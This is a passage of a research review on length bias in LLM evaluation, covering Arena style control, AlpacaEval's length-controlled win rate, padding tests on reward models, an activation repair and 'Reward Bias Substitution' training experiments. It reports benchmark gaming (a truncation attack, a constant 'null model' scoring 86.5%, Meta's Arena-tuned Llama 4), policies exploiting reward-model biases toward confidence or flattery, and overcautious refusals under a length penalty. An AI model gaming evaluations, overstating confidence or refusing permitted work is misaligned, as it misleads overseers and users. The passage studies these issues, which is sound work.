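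### When style control became the default

At first, style control was an alternative view of the leaderboard. A copy on Hugging Face from early 2025 has Grok 3 first in the ordinary ranking and third in a separate style-controlled column. Another copy, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, still had both columns on 12 June 2025.

On 26 August 2025 the site, by then called LMArena and since renamed Arena, announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat, and the team wanted to study these effects first. This exception makes sense only if style control had by then become the default elsewhere.

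The switch for text therefore probably came between mid-June and late August 2025. It could have come slightly earlier, because LMArena kept its old site running after launching a new one in late May, and the June copy may have drawn on the old site. In October 2026, LLM Reference still listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so anyone can see how much the adjustment affects a particular model.

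### Did voters' taste for length change?

Each style-control regression also estimates how strongly people's votes are associated with length. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the regression with added features for emoji and for the tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, close to the earlier 0.249. The next largest in magnitude was −0.043, for a negative tone. Emoji made almost no difference.

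Later that year, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and found the style coefficients "fairly stable" over time. So the advantage of a longer answer barely changed between August 2024 and July 2025. These coefficients measure voters' preferences, and they could stay the same even if every model on the site learned to write less, because they depend on which of two answers is longer, not on how long answers are overall.

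Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, a personal project with public code, used the same 2025 votes to try to predict the winners of 98,000 comparisons from 11 style features alone. For a randomly chosen winning answer and losing answer, the predictions ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor.

This regression didn't control for the strength of the models, so the coefficient for word count could reflect better models writing more. To check, Liu separately analyzed comparisons between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, and the coefficient fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. A large part of the apparent preference for length in the raw votes was therefore probably a preference for strong models that also wrote long answers. Style as a whole still predicted the winner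 of these close contests slightly better than chance (58.5%), and paragraphs and bullet points became more important. The coefficients aren't directly comparable with the Arena's, which come from a different set of features and already control for each model's strength.

### Length or quality?

The Arena's regression controls for a model's overall strength but, like Scale AI's, not for differences in quality among that model's answers. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If that answer wins, a regression that includes length but not accuracy attributes the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it wanted to run randomized trials, which could vary length independently of quality.

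AlpacaEval's adjustment has the same weakness. Suppose a model matches the baseline in quality and length on most topics, but its answers to cooking questions are longer and better, and it wins 68% of those comparisons. Another model pads its cooking answers to the same length without improving them, and the judge prefers them just as often. Because the lengths and verdicts are identical, the regression estimates that both models would win about 50% of comparisons at equal length. That is accurate for the model that pads, but it underrates the model with better answers.

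Dubois and colleagues define length as an undesirable influence on the judge, and accept that their method therefore also removes the effect of useful information that makes an answer longer. They list as a limitation the assumption that one would want to compare answers as if they had the same length. That assumption is reasonable if models can shorten or lengthen their answers on request with little loss of quality, but less reasonable for a user who will read the answers as they are. If one model gives a full set of instructions and the other leaves out a step, the user doesn't benefit from knowing that they might have tied at equal length.

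An independent measure of quality, such as whether an answer is correct, could show how large the length correction should be, but neither AlpacaEval nor the Arena has one for open-ended questions. A controlled score is therefore best read alongside the raw one. If a model leads on both, its lead does not depend on how much of the length effect reflects better answers. When the two scores disagree, as they did for Grok-2-mini, the model's ranking depends on a judgement about whether its longer answers were worth reading.

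### Gaming the adjusted score

A correction that gives short answers extra credit can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues tested this by truncating GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated set had a raw win rate of only 3.7%. But because its short answers lost and its full-length answers won, a plain regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

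To limit such attacks, the released version penalizes large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. The penalty reduced the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on models not used in such attacks.

The team also compared the regression with two simpler corrections that others had proposed. One averages the results separately for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then combines the two averages. The truncation attack raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The attack raised its score by only 3.6 points, but it was more sensitive than the regression to requests for detail or brevity, and its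 correlation with the Arena was 0.96. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be read as a win rate.

Correcting for length does not correct a judge's other weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant output to every instruction. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it because the output was short. A high length-controlled score is therefore not by itself proof of good answers, particularly when it is well above the raw score.

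### Did developers' incentives change?

The best-known case of a developer tuning a model for Arena voters came in April 2025, eight months after style control appeared, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena differed from the one the public could download. LMArena said in a statement that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

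Meta's customized model did well partly because of its writing style. LMArena found that it dropped in rank once the regression controlled for style and tone together, as did Grok 3, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. So LMArena already had a way to discount much of the model's appeal when Meta entered it, but the main ranking was still the uncorrected one, where the model could gain from its style. The case suggests that an optional correction does little to change incentives. It isn't evidence about a default correction, because the text ranking apparently adopted one only afterwards.

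Developers can also select for length unintentionally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Arena, reports that a few companies benefited from privately testing several variants of a model before release. A company that keeps the variant voters like best will tend to get whatever sways votes, including extra length. Arena's *FAQ* says that providers still test pre-release models on the site under codenames, and that a model's score appears on the public leaderboard if the company releases the model and it meets the site's rules. With style control as the default, a company that selects variants by their public ranking should gain less from length than it did in early 2025. It may gain more from features that the regression leaves out, which included tone when Meta entered its model.

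Style control also doesn't change the votes. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with the voters' choices and the token counts needed for style control. A developer who trains a reward model on those choices without using the token counts will pass the voters' preference for length on to the model, even when the leaderboard rankings are adjusted for length.

Open-model researchers quickly adopted AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but this did not reliably keep answers short. SimPO scored higher than DPO on this measure in all four comparisons described earlier, and its answers were also longer in three of them. With the length term set to zero, a padded answer neither gains nor loses credit for its length, unless the judge marks it down for padding. Developers who care only about the controlled score therefore have little reason to shorten answers.

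## Do recent reward models and AI judges still favour length?

Adjusting a score for length does not remove any preference the judge has for longer answers. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ on how strongly reward models and AI judges still favour length. The same reward model can score a padded answer lower in one test and favour the more elaborate answer in another. Two papers that tested the same five AI judges also reached very different results.

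### Padded answers to school mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues ran their grade-school mathematics test on five reward models. The test compares a wrong solution with a concise correct one and a padded correct one. The oldest model is DeBERTa, which the OpenAssistant project published in 2023. Three are from Skywork AI's 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were built on different language models. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

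Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote all the solutions. It attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one wrong solution, with similar lengths on average. The model then padded the correct solution without changing the final answer. The last column of the table gives the gap after a repair described below.

| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the padded correct answer | Gap (points) | Gap after repair |
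|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long. Padding the correct solutions raised its accuracy to 83.7% without making them any more correct, so it was evidently rewarding length. It would presumably have chosen padded incorrect solutions about as often, but the test didn't include any.

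The four newer models did the opposite. AllenAI's model chose the correct answer four times out of five when it was concise, but did little better than chance when it was padded. Padding therefore made the correct answer lose to a wrong one on at least a quarter of the problems.

### Did data curation cause an overcorrection?

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which they describe as curated to remove a preference for verbose answers. In their view, the curation went too far, a risk Bu and colleagues had already raised about earlier fixes.

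Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated the data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* with a much broader purpose. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to find out which labels were right. They worked on the first million or so in eight rounds. Language models wrote a short guide for each pair, describing what a good answer needed. Human annotators then used these guides to judge a portion of the pairs. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code.

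In each round, the team trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it against the human labels. They then looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong, and AI judges labeled these new pairs using similar human-labeled pairs as examples.

The remaining pairs went through automatic filters. AI judges decided a pair's label only when the existing one conflicted with the prediction of the reward model from the first stage. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

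None of these main steps targets length, but they could easily have made it less of an advantage. An answer that only looks thorough is less likely to win when the annotator has to check its facts. Annotators who followed the full procedure, including this checking, raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers. The process also started from an earlier Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), that collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset made to reduce biases in AI evaluators.

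The automatic filters may also have spread a bias against long answers. If the first-stage reward model had learned to penalise length, pairs in which the shorter answer won would have passed more often without further review. This is unconfirmed, because neither team ran the padding test on the same model trained with and without the curation.

A smaller experiment shows how training against a feature can overshoot. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length and four other features that reward models may overvalue, including list formatting and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o add it to rejected answers and retrained reward models on the resulting pairs. This reduced the models' disagreement with human raters by 3.4 percentage points for length, but raised it from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before retraining,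 the models had favoured lists only about as much as people did, and agreeable answers less than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Because the feature always appears in the losing answer in the added pairs, a reward model can learn to penalise it everywhere.

### Removing length from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the final layer computes the score from them. The team averaged the activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p that separates padded answers from concise ones. For any new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p before the final layer computes the score:

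h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose p · h is 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one, and the final layer subtracts 0.3 from the score for each unit along p. The padded answer then loses 0.9 more than the concise one. After the repair, p · h′ is zero for both, so this difference disappears. The same would happen if the final layer added 0.3 per unit, so the same method can correct both models that reward padding and models that penalize it.

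The repair closed nearly all of DeBERTa's gap and about three quarters of the gap for AllenAI's model and the two Qwen-based Skywork models. It closed only about a quarter of the gap for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose rise in accuracy on padded answers, from 67.7% to 69.8%, was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's gap closed because its accuracy on padded answers fell to 46.6%, which confirms that it had relied on little besides length. The newer models' gaps narrowed because they chose the padded correct answer more often, while their accuracy on concise answers changed by less than one point.

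General accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points, while the two larger Skywork models lost nothing. The same approach failed to fix the bias towards agreeing with the user, because models that agreed less with users' wrong suggestions also agreed less with their right ones. These results support Lambert's view that length is among the easier biases to fix.

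In a more practical test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. On mathematics problems, the repair raised the share of correct picks from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa, but changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points for the other four. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the repaired versions of DeBERTa and the Skywork models picked better answers than the originals slightly more than half the time, after adjusting for length. The repaired AllenAI model picked the better answer only 46.2% of the time.

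This test also showed a weakness in Huang and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the average score of answers of similar length from each answer's score. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength was 0.116, no better than the 0.10 before correction. All three Skywork models went from slightly favouring longer answers to slightly favouring shorter ones.

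The two results differ because some questions call for longer answers than others, so a trend across all questions may not hold among the answers to a single question. Choosing the best of 64 answers depends only on comparisons within a question. Reinforcement learning optimises against a reward model more strongly than picking from 64 answers does, and *Reward Bias Substitution* tests how well length corrections work in that setting.

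### Do the newer reward models dislike length, or only padding?

Fein and colleagues describe checking that the original solutions in the padding test were correct, but do not describe checking the rewritten ones. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to explain every step at length may introduce a false statement or a muddled step, even if it reaches the same final number. A lower reward score would then be justified. The repair doesn't resolve this problem, because the direction p comes from the same kind of rewriting and may capture clumsy or mistaken text as well as length.

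School mathematics is also an unusual case because further explanation adds little once the steps are clear, whereas an answer about planning a trip can keep adding useful detail for several paragraphs.

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, covers chat, code, safety and mathematics. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that each prompt comes with three good and three bad answers, one of each in a concise style, a detailed plain-text style and a detailed style with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A "hard" comparison pairs a good answer with a bad one in a more elaborate style, and an "easy" comparison pairs it with a bad one in a plainer style. A reward model that ignores style should do equally well on both. One that favours elaborate answers will do better on the easy comparisons, and one that penalizes them will do better on the hard ones.

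*RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test, evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report large gains since then. Their older reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on hard comparisons, while the newer Skywork-Llama-8B, built on the same language model, scored 86.5%.

The table compares the padding test with three other measurements. In every column, a positive number means the reward model favoured longer or more elaborate answers.

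| Reward model | Padding test (points) | Correlation with length, same mathematics problem | Correlation with length, same open-ended prompt | RM-Bench, easy minus hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.297 | +0.168 | not reported |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | +0.030 | −0.061 | not reported |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −0.005 | +0.065 | +21.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −0.024 | +0.088 | +35.5 |
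| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.022 | +0.134 | +10.5 |

DeBERTa favoured length in all of its tests. The three Skywork models gave padded mathematics solutions lower scores but favoured the more elaborate answers on RM-Bench, and their scores on open-ended prompts rose slightly with length. Their scores for ordinary mathematics solutions had almost no correlation with length, which suggests that they do not penalise length in general.

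The newer models therefore seem to penalize something narrower than length, perhaps repetition and explanations of the obvious, or perhaps only solutions far longer than usual. Favouring a wrong answer over a padded correct one is fairly called "overcorrection", provided that the padding introduced no errors. It doesn't mean that these models favour short answers in general, and training a chat model on their scores could still lengthen its answers to open-ended questions.

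The signs of a remaining preference for length may have other explanations. Longer answers from a small Llama model may be better, which would produce a positive correlation between length and scores without any bias. RM-Bench's elaborate answers often use Markdown as well as more words, and formatting can strongly affect judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges strongly preferred a Markdown version to plain prose with the same content, while two human annotators chose Markdown only 57% of the time.

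RewardBench 2 is less informative about length, because its accuracy scores combine cases where the better answer is longer with cases where it is shorter. Fein and colleagues instead calculated the rank correlation between reward and length across all of the benchmark's answers, which was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. These correlations pool answers to different questions, so they don't show whether a model favours the longer of two answers to the same question.

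### AI judges on padded answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested padding on everyday questions and collected human votes on the same answers. They took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model rewrite each answer to make it wordier, then rewrite the wordy version back into a plain one. Both answers in each pair were therefore rewrites, which avoids one problem with the mathematics test, where only the padded answer was rewritten. They tested four reward models trained on the older Skywork collection and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges.

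The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The AI judges disagreed with the majority of three human raters most often on length and on vagueness. However, some of the extra text added information. In the paper's example, a ten-word answer on the benefits of exercise grows to about 40 words and includes a new recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge could reasonably value that, though the rest of the added text is mostly inflated wording such as "muscular fortification".

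*Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Its bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested the same five judges and 16 others on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark with verdicts from human experts. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice.

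| AI judge | Bias score on padded pairs | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

On the padded pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favoured length. The results for the other two judges are too close to zero to establish a preference either way, since −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

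On MT-Bench, the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in early 2026. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern, and recommend that people checking an AI judge under standard instructions no longer prioritise it. They warn that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length, and do not claim that the bias is gone.

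Their recommendation seems premature. A correlation across naturally occurring answers does not hold quality fixed, so it can miss a bias that padded pairs reveal. The correlations are also surprisingly low. When the experts had a preference, the judges agreed with them about 79% to 85% of the time. If the experts favoured longer answers even slightly, as raters have in many other datasets, the judges' choices should have shown some correlation with length too. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders, and the calculation may have reversed the verdicts for the second order without also reversing the lengths, which would shrink the correlation towards zero.

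The padded pairs are more direct evidence, though they were few and tested on only five judges. They suggest that whether an AI judge favours padding depends on the model.

A judge with no preference for length can still reward it if its instructions do. Some developers now have an AI judge grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer during training with rubrics. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. There was no such link between length and meeting the criteria for leaving something out.

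## Does penalizing length cause other faults?

A length penalty lowers the reward for longer answers but does not correct the reward model's other mistakes. If the reward model also over-rewards a confident tone, a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may start to sound more confident instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this problem, in which correcting one bias pushes training towards another feature that the reward model over-rewards.

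### How one bias can replace another

Penalizing length is likely to make models sound more confident. They tend to hedge, qualify and elaborate when they are unsure, so cutting the hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. Reward models rarely penalize this. Earlier work that the paper cites found that they scored the same answer higher when it was given with a higher probability of being right. Fein and colleagues also found overconfidence among the biases that persist in good reward models. This bias may come from human raters, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

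The simplified calculation that predicted how far answers grow in training extends to other features. Suppose again that the reward rises by a for each token and the drift penalty has strength β. Cancelling the reward for length then changes the average of any other feature by

−a × cov / β

Here cov is the covariance between length and that feature in the starting model's answers. As before, a = 0.005 and β = 0.04. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens, and stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −0.2 with length, the covariance is −0.6 and average confidence rises by 0.075. The formula leaves out the reward model's own weight on confidence, because in this simple model that weight has the same effect before and after the fix. Confidence can rise just because the starting model's shorter answers were already more confident.

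A length penalty could also affect flattery. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge marked as endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. But when the researchers measured flattery by the models' separate one-word verdicts, they found no reliable link with length. Another team found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity also became more flattering, which suggests that a length penalty could sometimes reduce flattery.

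### A penalty that made a model less accurate

To test for substitution in training, the researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They trained with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

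The team then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which has no answer options. The models also stated the probability that each TriviaQA answer was right. The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets for two of the measures.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
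| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

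The stronger penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong while its confidence rose slightly. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The model's tendency to give way to users did not change significantly, but it was already so high that it could not have risen much.

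Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the length penalty and by 43 with the stronger penalty. The paper describes a shift from length to confidence, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The experiment does not establish why accuracy fell. The team did not count refusals, which would have scored as wrong answers, and did not directly test whether the reward model was rewarding the trained policy for confidence.

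The four runs at λ = 8 also seem to have differed a lot. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions would move accuracy by only about three points either way, so most of the interval from 0.29 to 0.52 must come from differences between runs.

The harm also depends on the strength of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the team capped them at 256. The weaker penalty more than cancelled that growth, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers 11% shorter than the starting model's. On this evidence, a length penalty is less risky for a developer who only wants to stop answers growing than for one who wants them much shorter than before.

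All of this comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Two results from other teams, both cited in the paper, make a wider problem plausible. In an audit of the same reward model, researchers rewrote answers without changing their length and found ten features that the model rewarded but a stronger AI judge disfavored, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. Miao and colleagues (2025) retested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even with the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers less often late in training, as the policy began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare them with those of an unpenalized policy.

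### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

RewardBench, RM-Bench and most other tests of reward models score a fixed collection of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can always determine whether a fix removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses one reward model, one fix and one set of test answers, but four different starting models. The reward model adds together length, true quality and a feature irrelevant to quality, and the fix removes length from the sum. What happens in training then depends on how the other two features vary with length in the starting model's own answers. The table adapts the proof, with confidence as the irrelevant feature:

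| In the starting model, longer answers are | Confidence after the fix | Quality after the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | Unchanged | Rises | Bias removed |
| Worse, and less confident | Rises | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| Better, and less confident | Rises | Falls | Substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

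Each row follows from the covariance formula. All four cases have the same test answers and scores, so any statistic computed from them is also the same.

The proof depends on test answers that differ from the starting model's. If the answers come from the starting model, researchers can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, though the estimate becomes unreliable once the trained policy writes answers that the starting model rarely would. Fixed tests can still be useful predictors. In one experiment, researchers trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and used each in turn as the true standard for policies optimized against the others. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

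Testing the policy's own answers before and after a fix shows whether quality changed and whether other features moved. The test requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and MMLU alone would have missed the lost accuracy in the researchers' own experiment. The researchers also have to choose in advance which features to measure, so the most they can certify is "no substitution within the measured panel". They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with two or more starting models.

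By their standard, a length fix is a complete success only if it leaves every other irrelevant feature unchanged. Even a fix that also made answers less flattering would count as contaminated.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate the answers that models write, so the proof does not cover them. But each reports only a preference score, and if the judge prefers a confident tone, more unjustified confidence could even raise that score.

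### A correction that passed the fixed test

The re-test of Huang and colleagues' correction, described earlier, gives a practical example. The correction nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all the AlpacaEval answers, but not among answers to the same prompt. The table gives the same-prompt correlations for each reward model before and after the correction, and the quality of the answers each one picked. A win rate below 50% means the corrected reward model picked worse answers than the original, after adjusting for length.

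| Reward model | Correlation, open-ended prompts | Correlation, mathematics | Win rate, open-ended | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | +0.297 → +0.015 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | +0.030 → +0.146 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | +0.022 → +0.112 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → +0.134 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
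| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → +0.074 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correction worked as intended on DeBERTa, the most biased of the five models, but it made the four newer ones favour shorter answers to open-ended prompts and longer solutions to mathematics problems. The mathematics result probably arises because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores. Scores therefore fall with length across problems, and cancelling that trend raises the scores of longer solutions to the same problem.

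The practical harm was small, apart from the 3.6 points of accuracy that AllenAI's model lost in mathematics. The team used the same untuned correction strength for every reward model, while Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, DPO on corrected rewards produced length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than DPO on uncorrected ones. Three of the five researchers who ran the re-test had helped develop the rival repair to activations, which did better in it. The re-test shows that a length bias can survive or reverse unnoticed, but it did not measure confidence or flattery, so it provides no evidence that another bias took its place.

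### What thirty published fixes measured

The researchers also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, many of them aimed at length bias. None had enough reported evidence to confirm that it removed a bias without side effects.

Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though the evidence for two of these comes only from the re-test. One of the other three, the length margin that Park and colleagues added to DPO, lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to about 45% at one setting. They called the change statistically insignificant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it was significant.

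Twelve more methods improved the answers that a policy wrote or a reward model selected, but their developers did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The developers of the remaining 13 did not isolate their method's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the developers measured confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment, in their trained policy's answers.

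This is a gap in the evidence, and most of these methods may work well. The survey's researchers judged them by a standard they had only just proposed. Some of the twelve have strong results. For example, RRM, a 2025 method that trains a reward model on extra pairs mixing answers from different prompts, raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening its answers. The reward model's score on reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6, which RRM's developers attributed to the type of question.

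### Can shorter answers be just as accurate?

Models sometimes answer more accurately when they write less. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked seven models to answer those 115 briefly, for example in under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell by about three percentage points from 84.4%. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

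The size of that gain is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt had more room to help than to hurt. The large models in this test also had an unusually big deficit, and Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

The brief prompts changed the format as well as the length. For multiple-choice problems, the ordinary prompt gave the question and the word "Answer", and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no clear choice of letter. The brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that the program could read more easily. Two of Hakim's results fit this explanation:

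- A prompt that allowed only the final answer, with no reasoning, still raised the large models' accuracy to 61.7%.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". There the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

Hakim has another explanation for BoolQ, that combining information from several sentences takes more words. A manual check also found that the program had read 98.5% of 200 random responses correctly. But the 115 problems are under 8% of the total, so misreadings could still be common among them.

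*The Virtues of Brevity*, a 2025 paper, reports that sampling several solutions and keeping the shortest is highly effective for models that reason at length before answering. It proposes that these models write concisely when they are confident and at length when they overthink. Choosing the shortest solution relies on this existing link between brevity and confidence. A training penalty may weaken the link, because it rewards brevity whether or not the model is confident.

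Training can also keep answers short without an obvious loss. The redesigned reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* raised a model's chat score, and the average answer was almost the same length at the end of training as at the start. Answers grew early in training and shrank after the score levelled off, which suggests that the reward first allowed useful additions and then removed the excess. However, a chat score might not reveal a loss of factual accuracy like the one on TriviaQA.

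Telling a model to be brief can do harm even without training it to be brief. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models for hallucination and other faults. The benchmark's developers at the testing company Giskard, quoted by DIGIT, said that asking for a short answer made most of the models tested less factually reliable and, in the worst cases, cut resistance to hallucination by 20%. One plausible reason is that correcting a false assumption in a question takes more words than accepting it.

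In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less verbose, and withdrew it four days later because, combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality. The instruction limited final responses to 100 words and the text between the agent's actions to 25 (InfoQ, 2026). Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests during the later investigation showed a 3% drop.

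## Have the answers of deployed chat models become shorter?

Average length alone can't show whether answers to the same kind of request have become shorter, because people may now ask for more. A fairer test uses questions for which a short answer is clearly enough and measures how much text the model adds beyond that.

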